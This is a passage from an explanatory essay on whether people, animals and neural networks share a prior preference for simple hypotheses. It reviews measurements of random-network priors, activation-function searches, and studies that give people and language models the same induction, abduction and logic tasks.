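The Himba matter here because few of these experiments cross cultures. Lombrozo's students came from one elite American university, and most of the other participants were Americans or students too. Finding the same preference in Paris and Namibia rules out geometry lessons as its only source. The preference could still be learned, since both groups live among upright trunks, level water and symmetrical faces, and people may acquire similar expectations from similar surroundings. But the baboons have seen trunks and faces as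 well, and their enclosure and test screens were full of right angles. People must therefore also have something that baboons lack, whether in their brains or in the language and tools they grow up with.

The preference for regular shapes is therefore a good candidate for a contingent one, since a capable primate gets by without it. But it isn't unique to humans. In 2025 Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows, trained to peck whichever of six figures differed from the rest, also did better when the quadrilaterals were regular. The last common ancestor of crows and people lived more than 300 million years ago, far earlier than the one people share with baboons, so crows and people probably developed the preference separately. The study tested only two birds, though, and they may have used some other cue correlated with right angles.

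## Measurements of the priors of neural networks

The children and crows in these experiments had already seen a good deal of the world, so it is hard to say how much of their preference for simple or regular things they had learned. A neural network has not been exposed to any data before its training starts. Researchers can also create millions of untrained networks and count how often each behavior occurs, which measures a network's prior far more directly than anyone can measure a child's.

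### A prior without data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers usually start with random weights and train the network by adjusting them until its outputs match a set of examples. Any choice of weights, even a random one, fixes a function, which pairs each possible input with an output. If we draw the weights at random many times, the share of draws that produce a given function is its prior probability.

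Even a network with a single artificial neuron has an uneven prior. Suppose two switches work a lamp, and write +1 for a switch that is up and −1 for one that is down. The neuron multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the lamp on if the total is above zero:

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0

The switches have four settings, so there are sixteen possible functions. If we draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, we can work out each function's probability by geometry.

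| What the lamp does | Functions of this type | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on, stays off, or depends on one switch only | 6 | 10.8% |
| Is on at exactly one setting, or off at exactly one | 8 | 4.4% |
| Is on when the switches agree, or on when they differ | 2 | 0 |

An even prior would give each function a probability of 6.25 per cent. Suppose the lamp is on when both switches are up and off when both are down. Four functions fit, and two of them depend on only one switch. If we throw away every draw that contradicts the data, 71 per cent of the remaining draws produce one of those two. They come up more often because more combinations of weights produce them, not because we built a preference for them into the neuron.

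### Ten billion random networks

One neuron cannot make the lamp respond to whether the switches agree, but larger networks can express nearly every function of their inputs. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the prior of a network with seven switches as inputs, two layers of forty neurons and a single output. Seven switches have 128 settings, which allow 2^128 functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. In ten billion draws, some functions turned up again and again. If all functions were equally probable, the chance of drawing any of them twice would be less than one in a billion billion. A curve fitted to the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 per cent. If the curve also holds for functions too rare to observe, the rarest are about 39 orders of magnitude less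 probable.

To find out whether the common functions were simple, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each one as a string of 128 digits, with a 1 for each setting of the switches that turns the output on. No program can compute a string's Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they estimated it with the Lempel-Ziv measure from data compression, which counts the new pieces that appear as the string is read from left to right. The function "on when the last switch is up" gives 010101 and so on, which soon stops producing new pieces. All the highly probable functions had low counts. Probability also fell with the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, which is close to Feldman's measure, and with how readily a change in the input changed the output.

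They had expected this pattern because of a general bound on what random inputs to a simple process will produce:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The reasoning is the same as for the monkey whose typing a computer runs as a program, with random weights in place of the typing. The bound is not specific to neural networks, since it also describes how RNA molecules fold. But it only limits how probable a complex function can be. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that it does not prove that a given network is biased at all, so the bias still has to be measured by counting how often random weights produce each function.

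### Weakening the bias

Counting alone could not show that the bias explains why networks predict well. All the networks in the early studies had about the same bias, so some other property they shared might have been the reason. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to vary the bias.

They kept the seven switches but used ten layers of forty neurons, and each neuron passed its total through a function called tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve, varied its width, σ, from 1 to 8, and used a hundred million random draws for the measurements. Increasing σ weakens the bias towards simple functions. When the weights are small, tanh is nearly a straight line, so similar inputs produce similar outputs. Large weights make each neuron jump between values close to −1 and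 1, and after ten layers, flipping a single switch can change the output almost unpredictably.

The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers chose a target function, simple or complex.
2. They showed the network its outputs at 64 of the 128 settings.
3. They trained the network until it got all 64 right.
4. They tested it on the other 64 settings.
5. They repeated this from a thousand random starting points.

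About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 outputs, so fitting the examples does almost nothing to determine the other outputs. When the target was simple, networks with σ = 1 did well on the unseen settings, and networks with σ = 8 did much worse, though both had fitted the examples perfectly. For comparison, a learner that picks with equal probability from all the functions that fit did no better than chance. All the learners did badly on very complex targets. They would do equally badly on average over all possible targets, in keeping with the no-free-lunch theorem.

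The result for σ = 8 is surprising because those networks are still strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. This isn't enough to make a simple function the likely outcome, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. There are about a million functions with a complexity of 20 bits and about 10^30 with a complexity of 100 bits. If the probability of each function falls as 2^(−K), the greater number of complex functions exactly offsets their lower individual probabilities, and the network is as likely to produce a 100-bit function as a 20-bit one. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), each 20-bit function is still about 5 × 10^21 times as probable as each 100-bit one, but the network produces 100-bit functions 256 times as often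 as 20-bit ones.

The networks with σ = 8 thus have the kind of prior that the counting argument allowed, under which each complex hypothesis is improbable but the truth is almost certain to be complex. With σ = 1, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), the same form as Solomonoff's prior, and random draws produce simple and complex functions about equally often. The abstract of the published paper says that the bias toward simple functions "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions with complexity. The 2023 version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, says only that the bias is "strong enough to counteract" that growth. The older wording is probably safer, since the measured distribution over complexities is only nearly flat and the complexities are estimates.

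A further test separates the effect of simplicity from the effect of having fewer functions to choose from. The researchers set a ceiling on complexity and discarded any function above it. The unbiased learner did best when the ceiling equalled the target's complexity, and its error grew linearly as the ceiling rose further, as expected from the Occam bound. Raising the ceiling made little difference to the network with σ = 1, because it seldom produced functions far more complex than the target. A strong prior thus has the same effect as restricting the hypotheses, without anyone having to know where to set the limit.

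According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee for *Nature Communications*, where the paper appeared, called a ten-layer network with seven inputs "extremely unrealistic" and wanted a title that limited the claim to such networks. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learn about magnets from similarly simple models, and that larger networks gave much the same results. They had also trained networks to classify a thousand handwritten digits or five thousand small photographs, and these networks made more mistakes on new images as σ increased.

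The referee is right that we cannot infer from a result for seven switches what will be simple for a language model with billions of weights. But one clear case is enough to show that a preference for simplicity can arise in something that nobody selected for reasoning, and the counting was possible only because this case is so small.

### What training adds

Networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by drawing random weights until some of them fit. SGD starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. It might have a bias of its own, and many researchers thought this bias was the main reason networks predict well.

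Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared trained networks with networks whose random weights happen to fit the same examples. In each experiment they trained between ten thousand and a million networks on the same examples and recorded how each one labelled a set of new cases. They then estimated how often random weights that fitted the examples would produce the same labels. Finding such weights by chance would take far too long, so they used an approximation that becomes exact when the layers are infinitely wide. The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several network designs and several kinds of data, including handwritten digits and film reviews, and they also agreed for several variants of SGD. Among the functions that fit the examples, the probabilities under random weights varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training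 mostly found the few most probable ones.

To a first approximation, then, training behaves like throwing away every draw that contradicts the data. Most of the bias is in the network before training starts. Changing the variant of SGD, or the number of examples it uses at each step, had small but measurable effects.

This agreement also helps with a puzzle about very flexible networks, which get no useful guarantee from the VC dimension. A theorem by David McAllester, in the later form that Valle Pérez and colleagues use, puts the prior in place of the number of hypotheses. Let P be the probability that random weights fit all m examples. If a learner picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probabilities, then with probability at least 1 − δ its expected error satisfies

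ln(1/(1 − error)) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

Suppose a thousand examples are each labelled "yes" or "no", and δ is 0.05. An unbiased learner has one chance in 2^1000 of fitting them, so the theorem's upper bound on the error is about 51 per cent, no better than a coin toss. If the network's prior raises P to only 10^−50, the bound falls to about 12 per cent. Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated such bounds for standard sets of images and found that the bounds followed the true errors fairly well.

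The theorem, like the Occam bound, does not depend on simplicity. The networks do well because their prior suits these data, and there is independent evidence that the data are simple. Each image in the standard set of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, but Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite one estimate, in a supplement to their paper, that the images vary in only about fifteen independent ways.

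Training may matter more in larger systems. The infinitely wide networks used in the comparison, unlike practical networks, cannot learn new features from their data, and the SGD experiments covered only choices between two classes. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases that training adds to the simplicity bias of random weights. Training can also reinforce that simplicity bias. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that networks learn a nearly linear function first and more complex functions later, so a network whose training stops early may end up with a simpler function than the prior alone would suggest.

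### Networks without the bias

The bias depends on how a network is built. Its designers choose an activation function, which each neuron applies to its total before passing on the result. Tanh is one, but the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, has been more popular. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Damien Teney and colleagues showed in 2024 that random weights overwhelmingly give functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. The same work found that ReLUs are critical to the simplicity bias of ordinary designs. Widening the spread of the weights hardly affects the bias in ReLU networks, which is why Mingard and colleagues had to use tanh.

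In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked which bias works best for a given task. They used a program to design the network's activation function, which was made of straight segments joining about fifty movable points. The program repeatedly trained a network with the current function, then adjusted the function to improve predictions on examples the network had not trained on. Because the function could take almost any shape, the search could produce a stronger simplicity bias, a weaker one, or something else.

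The search hardly improved on ReLUs for classifying images. When it started from a ReLU, it found a smooth version very similar to one that engineers already use. New activation functions clearly helped when the networks were given the same images but had to output each digit as a quantity, such as the number 8 for a picture of an 8. They helped by making the networks learn more complex functions. Greater complexity probably helps here because a small change in ink can turn a 3 into an 8, and the output then has to jump by five.

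Tables of mixed facts, such as dates and categories, are another case. Two records that differ only in the day of the week may need quite different answers, whereas two nearly identical photographs usually show the same thing. On sixteen such data sets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, an older method that sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, but networks with the new activation functions caught up. ReLUs did quite well on some of the tables, where the best functions were simple.

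These results count against calling a simplicity bias instrumentally necessary for good prediction in general. The bias seems close to the best choice for classifying images, but a handicap for some other ordinary tasks. However, none of these learners had a uniform prior. They differed in how strongly they favoured simple functions.

Some learners have an even prior. Mingard and colleagues prove in their supplement that a tanh network approaches an even prior as layers are added, if its weights are drawn from a wide enough distribution. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (Pointing, 2024) gives a second case, from quantum computing. A quantum neural network encodes its input in the state of a few quantum particles, passes them through a circuit with adjustable settings, and measures the result. Pointing drew the settings at random and recorded the resulting functions, as Valle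 Pérez and colleagues had done with weights.

The bias depended on the method of encoding. Basis encoding turns each string of switches into a fully distinct state. Pointing proved that a network with this encoding that can express every function has no bias, whatever the design of its circuit. An intuitive explanation is that the encoding discards similarity. The settings 000 and 001 become as different from each other as 000 and 111, so the answer for one setting provides no information about the answers for its neighbours. Amplitude encoding did produce a simplicity bias, but even with three switches the network could not express parity, the function that is on when an odd number of switches are up.

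Pointing found that two further encodings, which had seemed to favour simple functions, favoured functions that give nearly the same answer everywhere. Such functions compress well, but the networks predicted poorly on the alternating pattern 0101 and so on, which is also simple but has as many 1s as 0s. The distinction matters for ordinary networks too, because a bias towards near-constant functions would hardly count as Occam's razor. Ordinary networks seem to have a broader bias towards simplicity. Mingard and colleagues report from earlier work that, among functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, ReLU networks produce the alternating pattern much more often than they produce the average function.

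So a trainable model can fit its examples without favouring simplicity, but a model with no bias at all has no basis for predicting new cases.

### Transformers and other people's data

Most of these experiments used small, older kinds of networks, whereas nearly all the systems that now write text and computer code are transformers, which process a sequence by weighing each item against the others. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues claimed that the preference for low complexity extends across subjects. They reported that networks designed for images could also compress unrelated data, such as tables, and that language models were more likely to generate sequences of low complexity, even when their weights were still random. If that is right, a network built for one sort of data has a prior that is useful for many others, and part of that prior does not come from human text.

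*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists the work of Goldblum and colleagues among studies of simplicity bias in trained models, but it also cites research that points to a lack of such a bias. In one of those studies, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that the language models they examined added and multiplied using a large collection of rules of thumb. The method children learn at school is much shorter to state and works for every pair of numbers.

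Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, applied their search to small transformers trained from scratch. They replaced two of the standard operations with adjustable lines, which they optimised for one task at a time. The altered transformers did much better on eight exercises in symbol manipulation, such as adding four-digit numbers and checking whether brackets balance. They learned addition two to three times as fast. But an alteration that suited one exercise seldom helped with another, and often made the network worse at it than a standard transformer. On English text and computer code, the gains were small but carried over from one collection of text to another.

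Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard design is well suited to natural language, less suited to code, and poorly suited to exact procedures. They think this challenges a view they attribute to Goldblum and colleagues, that one architecture can be optimal for a vast range of tasks. The two findings are compatible if we read Goldblum and colleagues as claiming only that a general prior is better than none on nearly every subject, since it could still be worse on each subject than a prior made for it.

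One of the exercises also shows that what is simple for a transformer can have little in common with what is simple for people. The task was to repeat a sequence of symbols. A standard transformer learned to do this for sequences of up to ten symbols but failed completely on longer ones. It had not learned the rule that people would call simplest, "write it again", although that rule fitted all its examples. A better method of marking positions in the sequence helped, and an altered activation function helped further, so the failure came at least partly from the design. Large commercial models copy long passages without trouble, but they have far more data to learn from.

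A strong simplicity bias can also mislead transformers when their examples contain errors. *Sometimes less is more*, another study from 2026, examines functions that depend on only a few of their inputs. It presents specially constructed data sets on which transformers fail to learn from noisy examples because of their extreme simplicity bias.

### Who chose the networks, and what counts as simple

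Nobody selected Valle Pérez's ten billion random networks for any trait, so a preference for simplicity can evidently come from how a machine is built. Similarly, mutation may favour simple leaves before selection begins. Lorenz's account of inherited forms of thought is therefore not the only possible explanation for why a reasoner would prefer simplicity before any experience.

Engineers, however, had arrived at the design of those networks by trying many activation functions and many ways of setting the weights, and keeping those that predicted well. Teney and colleagues think this trial and error produced designs well tuned to popular tasks. As some evidence, their search rediscovered the usual activation functions on the image tasks that had guided the field, and found better ones for other tasks. One referee of Mingard's paper similarly suggested that engineers, by tinkering, had implicitly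 found biases like those that evolution produces. The designers were selecting for accuracy rather than simplicity, but the two go together when the data are simple. Wide-weighted tanh networks are rare in practice because they predicted less well and engineers dropped them.

Mingard and colleagues go further and suggest that the success of networks in many sciences must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. They may be right, but people also chose which problems to give the networks and published successes more readily than failures. The networks' difficulties with tables and arithmetic suggest that their priors match only some parts of the world.

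The measurements also face the old problem of defining "simple". The measures in these studies mostly agree, but all of them start from a list of inputs that someone has chosen. Parity, for example, is complex by both Pointing's measure and Feldman's, though a few words of English are enough to describe it. One of the quantum encodings has a strong bias towards parity because its inventors designed it that way, and a network that uses it predicts parity well.

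The neuron with two switches can reproduce Goodman's puzzle if its inputs instead record whether a stone is green or blue and whether someone examines it before 2100. "Green" depends on only one input, so it is among the six most common functions. If +1 stands for "green" and for "before 2100", "grue" is the function that is on when the inputs agree, which the neuron can never learn. If the first input is changed to record whether the stone is grue or bleen, "grue" becomes one of the six most common functions and "green" becomes the function that is on when the inputs agree. No setting of the weights can then compute "green", even though the weights are drawn from the same bell curve as before.

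## The same tests given to people and to machines

Lombrozo's students diagnosed aliens, while the networks with seven switches learned when an output should be on. Both favoured simplicity in some sense, but the tasks were too different to show whether they share a preference. Researchers have since given people and networks the same tasks and scored their answers the same way.

### Ten dots and two flower beds

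Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, used a game whose best strategy they could calculate. A screen shows two shapes, such as a single point and a short line above it, and ten red dots. The computer has picked one of the shapes at random, picked a random spot on it, and scattered the dots around that spot. The player has to say which shape the dots came from. The instructions compared the dots to seeds from a flower growing in one of two flower beds.

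The line is the more flexible explanation, because the flower could have stood anywhere along it. Suppose the line is one unit long and one unit away from the point, the dots scatter with a standard deviation of one unit, and their centre falls exactly halfway between the point and the middle of the line. A player who compares only those two distances has no reason to prefer either answer. But every other spot on the line is further from the centre of the dots than its middle is, so on average the line makes these dots only about 70 per cent as probable as the point does. The point is therefore the better answer, with a probability of about 59 per cent. This Bayesian penalty on flexible hypotheses is small here. The line becomes the better answer once the centre of the dots is about 54 per cent of the way from the point to the middle of the line.

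Piasini and colleagues measured how much weight players gave to four features that make a shape complex. A score of 0 means the player considered only distance, and 1 means the player gave the feature the same weight as the best strategy does. About fifty people played the version designed for each feature, 202 in all. Another 201 people saw the same kinds of screen but had to say which shape was nearest to the centre of the dots, a task in which allowing for complexity could only cause mistakes.

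| Feature | A shape is more complex if | Asked for the source | Asked for the nearest shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | it extends in more directions, as a line does and a point does not | 4.66 | 2.29 |
| Boundary | its best-fitting spot is at one of its ends | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Volume | it is longer | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Robustness | it curves away from the dots, so that the fit worsens quickly on either side of the best spot | 2.21 | 2.27 |

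People who had to find the source took account of all four features, but seldom gave them the right weight. They gave far too much to dimensionality and too little to volume. Piasini and colleagues suggest that people rely on what is easy to judge. Telling a line from a point is easy, but judging volume means considering every place the flower could have stood. Individuals also varied a great deal, and those whose scores for dimensionality or robustness were furthest from 1 tended to make the most mistakes.

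The players are very unlikely to have learned these preferences from the game. Making the right allowance for complexity would have gained them only about five extra correct answers over the whole session, and they received feedback only after every hundred screens. The people asked for the nearest shape had no reason to allow for complexity, but they made nearly the same allowances. Of the four scores, only the one for dimensionality fell much, and it was also the least certain.

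Piasini and colleagues then trained fifty neural networks on each task. Those that learned to find the source gave complexity almost the ideal weight and were more accurate than people. Those that learned to find the nearest shape gave almost no weight to any of the four features. So these networks acquired a preference for simplicity only when it improved their accuracy, while people kept theirs even when it made them less accurate.

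This doesn't show that the human preference is innate. The networks had extensive training on one task, with the correct answers supplied. The people had a short practice session after decades of situations in which flexible explanations, such as "a ghost did it", had turned out to be poor. A fairer comparison would train a network to find the source, then give it only as much practice at finding the nearest shape as the people had. The network might well keep its earlier preference, as people did.

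The result is also consistent with the evidence that networks favour simple functions. In this game, a function is the whole rule that takes a screen and returns an answer. "Choose the nearest shape" is probably a simpler rule than "choose the nearest shape, but make an allowance for flexibility", so a network biased towards simple functions should have no trouble learning to ignore the simplicity of the shapes. Piasini and colleagues also distinguish the complexity of the hypotheses a network compares from the complexity of the function it uses to compare them. A learner could favour simple hypotheses without favouring simple functions, or the reverse.

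### Asking a language model for its prior

Counting random networks is practical only when the networks are small. For large language models, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths tried iterated learning in 2024, using each of a model's answers to generate its next question. They told a model how many of ten coin tosses had come up heads and asked it to predict the number in a hundred. They then simulated ten tosses of a coin with the predicted bias, gave the model that result, and repeated the procedure. These chains of predictions ended with coins that always landed heads or always landed tails. Taken at face value, this meant the model expected most coins to be completely biased. Earlier work with people had suggested that they have a similar expectation.

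Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a more mundane explanation. Suppose a model has no expectations about coins and repeats the proportion it is given, so that after seeing 7 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 70 in 100. If the next ten tosses are drawn with that chance of heads, they may give 6 heads, or 8, and the model will then repeat the new proportion. The number of heads wanders until it reaches 0 or 10, where it stays because every later toss will land the same way. On average the number doesn't change from one round to the next, so a chain that starts with 7 heads has a 70 per cent chance of ending with all heads. The procedure alone produces an end point that looks like a strong prior. In principle the same could happen with people.

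Cui and Yu's remedy is to start the chains in different places. If the model chooses among hypotheses in proportion to their probability, every chain should end with the same spread of answers. GPT-4o mini failed this test because its results depended on the starting number, as they would if it merely repeated what it was given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around half heads wherever they began, which is what most people would expect of a coin. GPT-4o ended with all heads from every starting point, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that the end point is a prior. When asked how long a man of a given age would live, all six models settled on much the same answers from every starting point.

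So the method works for some models and some questions. Even then, it reveals expectations already shaped by training data, such as text about lifespans. These are not priors in the sense used for random networks, which have not been trained on any data.

The same difficulty affects *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), in which the researchers passed text rather than numbers down a chain. In each of ten generations, they trained a fresh copy of a model on text written by the previous copy. Language became more regular along the chain, and they report that the loss of rarer forms closely followed a curve measured in people. But they ran each condition only five times. More importantly, every copy started from a model already trained on human writing, which reflects people's own preference for regular forms.

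### What "wudsy" means

Feldman found that people have more trouble learning rules that take longer to state. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a related test that other psychologists had already given to people. An invented word such as "wudsy" applies to only some objects. The learner sees up to five objects at a time, differing in size, colour and shape, says which are wudsy, and is then told the answers. The 112 rules included simple ones such as "blue" and more complex ones such as "the same colour as another object in the set".

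After about 75 objects, people and the best models were about equally accurate. Over the last quarter of the objects, people labelled 83.5 per cent correctly, Google's small Gemma 7B 84.0 per cent and GPT-4 81.3 per cent. GPT-4 did better than people on rules about an object's own features and worse on rules that compared an object with others in its set. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

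When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state each rule as well as apply it, its labels agreed with its stated rule about 96 per cent of the time. But the statements were often needlessly long. For "small and blue" it gave "small blue (circle or rectangle or triangle)", listing every shape in the test. For "circle or blue" it gave "blue or (yellow or green circle)". Both pick out exactly the right objects. A Bayesian model that favours short formulas found the short version each time. When a rule compared objects with one another, GPT-4 never ended with a correct statement of it. Instead, it combined features of objects that had fit the rule so far.

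GPT-4 may therefore have learned the rules without preferring short ones, or it may have found short rules and described them at length. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites findings that language models favour wordy answers and people favour brief ones, which makes the second explanation plausible. The paper is about languages that people and models develop together, but this difference matters for any test that relies on what a model writes.

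Nobody knows what rules the people had in mind, because their descriptions were too vague to analyse. Loo and colleagues suggest that people may also add one feature after another to cover new examples, with no strong preference for short rules. Feldman's result could still hold if so, because his hardest rule, about an even number of features, also takes a long list of cases to cover. It should therefore be hard to learn whether or not people prefer short rules.

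Loo and colleagues then trained Gemma on people's answers, including the wrong ones. It accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers about new lists of objects, more than the Bayesian model did, though that model had also been fitted to human answers. When they trained Gemma on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6 per cent of the variation. Much of the resemblance therefore came from learning people's mistakes. The model trained on people's answers is useful for studying human learning, but it isn't evidence that a machine would develop human habits by itself.

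### Finding the simplest explanation

Loo and colleagues noticed the long rules in passing, but Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested directly whether models find the simplest adequate explanation. They invented small worlds of creatures with made-up names, so that a model could not have read the answers anywhere. In one world, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are rainy. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain why they are rainy.

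The expected answer is "dalpists are rainy", which covers all three cases. "Rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy" also explains the observations, but it uses three hypotheses when one is enough. Sun and Saparov therefore scored each answer on whether it explained the observations and, separately, on whether it matched the simplest explanation.

All seven models scored above 80 per cent on both measures when the world had a single level of categories and one hypothesis was missing. They did much worse when categories were nested and several hypotheses were missing. The two strongest, GPT-5.4 and o3, could nearly always explain the observations in the shallower worlds, but they found the simplest explanation less often, and the gap widened as the worlds got deeper. Typical failures were adding "every dropant is rainy" after "every gomper is rainy" had already covered the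 dropants, or offering an observation as its own explanation.

Sun and Saparov conclude that models cannot match "human-level parsimony", but their evidence doesn't support the comparison, because they never asked people to produce explanations. They asked three people with graduate degrees to choose, for each of a hundred problems, which of three explanations best explained the facts and was most concise. The choices agreed with Sun and Saparov's measure of quality 79 per cent of the time. This shows that the measure captures what people mean by a good, concise explanation, but not that people would have come up with one. On a problem with some fifty facts and twenty observations, many people would surely have failed.

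The test also doesn't separate preferring simple explanations from being able to find them, since a person who likes short proofs may still write long ones. Stronger models and models given a step-by-step template came closer to the simplest answer, which suggests that the models failed at least partly because their search was limited. Showing models the same three candidates that the people saw would test their preference more directly.

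It is also not obvious that a good reasoner must give the expected answer. "Dalpists are rainy" implies that gergits are rainy, though nobody in that world has seen a gergit. The three narrower hypotheses leave open whether gergits are rainy. The single hypothesis is simpler because it claims more, and a cautious reasoner could decline to generalize that far from three creatures.

Later work has broadened the tests without settling this point. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, 2026) reports that models rarely revise their initial hypothesis when evidence arrives bit by bit. This weakness would keep a model from reaching a better explanation, whatever kind of explanation it prefers. A survey, *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), finds that training seldom targets the quality of explanations, and suggests rewarding models for simplicity and other explanatory virtues. If developers do so, tests of this type will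 measure preferences that the developers rewarded in training.

### Conclusions that sound true

The comparison is closer for deduction, because models and people make some of the same mistakes. People tend to accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion and to reject valid ones when they don't. For example, the argument "every oak has leaves and every tree has leaves, so every oak is a tree" has a true conclusion but is invalid, since replacing "oak" with "rose bush" keeps the premises true and makes the conclusion false. The argument "every mammal can fly and every whale is a mammal, so every whale can fly" is valid, though its conclusion is false. Psychologists call this tendency a content effect, because people are influenced by an argument's content when its validity should depend only on its form. Researchers have found the same effect in language models since 2022.

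The effect of believability on language models' judgments of validity was still enough of a problem in 2026 that a public competition addressed it. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes the competition's 960 arguments, which were divided equally among the four combinations of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. A team's score fell if believability affected its system's verdicts. Some teams avoided the problem by having the language model do less of the logic. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a model only translates each argument into symbols, and a conventional theorem-proving program decides whether it is valid. The same paper cites a 2025 study of the circuits inside language models, in which Kim and colleagues found mechanisms for reasoning that do not depend on content but are entangled with the models' knowledge of the world.

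More recent evidence suggests a model can overcome the effect if it works through the problem first. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested this with chains of comparisons, such as statements ranking American states by population. Some chains reversed the real order. When Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model, had to answer at once, it tended to follow the real order, and its answers matched the reversed chain less often than chance. When it could reason before answering, it followed the chain. It then used more reasoning for states further apart in the chain, as one would expect if it was linking the comparisons one by one. Other models showed the same pattern with other real-world orderings.

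Content effects don't show that models lack logic, just as they don't show that people lack it. The constitutive argument allows a thinker to make many errors. Whether a reasoner treats its errors as errors matters more than whether it makes them. Qwen's change of answer after reasoning is some evidence that it treats them that way, but developers train such models to reason their way to correct answers, so the change may show only that the training worked.

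Relying on background knowledge is also sensible in most circumstances. Someone who reads that Wyoming has more people than California should usually suspect a misprint. But relying on background knowledge is a mistake when the question is what follows from the premises. People need some schooling to separate that question from the question of what is true, and models have been trained on a great deal of text by people with such schooling.

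### Features that people cannot see

Image recognition is a case where people and machines learned from the same examples but generalised differently. In the 2010s researchers found that they could alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that no one would notice, yet a neural network that had labelled it correctly would now confidently label it a cat. Most researchers took these altered pictures, known as adversarial examples, as signs of a defect in the networks.

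Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2019 and tested it with an ingenious experiment:

1. They altered photographs imperceptibly until a trained network misclassified them, so that a picture of a dog, for instance, counted as a cat.
2. They gave each altered picture the label that the network had given it. To a person, the resulting collection looked like photographs with the wrong labels.
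3. They trained a new network on this collection.
4. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs.

The new network recognised real cats far more often than it would have by chance. It could not have learned this from anything people could see in the training pictures, because they saw a dog labelled "cat". The invisible alterations must have contained patterns that also occur with cats in ordinary photographs. The original network had been using such patterns all along, so its mistakes came partly from learning something true about the data.

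The American philosopher Cameron Buckner connected this with Goodman's riddle in 2020. A person and a network both learn from pictures labelled "cat". The person projects shape, ears and whiskers, and the network also projects a faint texture that predicts the label equally well or better. Nothing in the pictures determines which property ought to be projected. People find the texture as unnatural as grue, but Goodman argued that seeming unnatural is not a reason to reject a property. Buckner asked whether such features are proper objects of science that people happen to be unable to perceive, or artefacts of how networks process images.

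Researchers can test this case now, whereas no one can tell before 2100 whether a reasoner is projecting grue. Ears and textures usually go together, but researchers can separate them by altering a picture, and people and networks then give different answers. This is direct evidence that two successful learners can project different properties from the same labelled examples.

The networks' choice is a mistake if the texture doesn't help identify cats in photographs from outside the collection. If the texture belongs to cats' fur, relying on it is no more a mistake than a bee's recognising flowers by their ultraviolet markings. If it comes from the cameras or websites that supplied the photographs, a network that relies on it will fail on pictures from elsewhere, just as grue would fail in 2100. Ilyas's experiment tested the new network on photographs from the same source as the originals,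 so its results are consistent with both possibilities.

### Agreement that models may have inherited

Disagreements like this one are informative because nobody taught the networks to disagree. Agreement between people and language models is harder to interpret, because the models learn from human writing, including research on the psychology of reasoning that describes both the usual mistakes and the right answers. A model that reasons like a person may have arrived at the same norm because the norm is useful, or simply copied it.

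*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) shows that models readily copy preferences they are told people have. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had exactly equal value, and that people had been found to prefer, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed sum and a lottery that paid in one currency or the other. They were much more willing to take the fixed sum when it was in the currency people were said to prefer. This tendency weakened when the fixed sum was worth half as much as the lottery, so their choices also depended on the amounts at stake.

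In another version, people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that they liked Tenits more, since someone who valued the two equally would also choose the 12. The models still favoured Tenits. They also copied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, from scientific abstracts that described it as a bias. Their choices showed more loss aversion when the abstract described a stronger bias.

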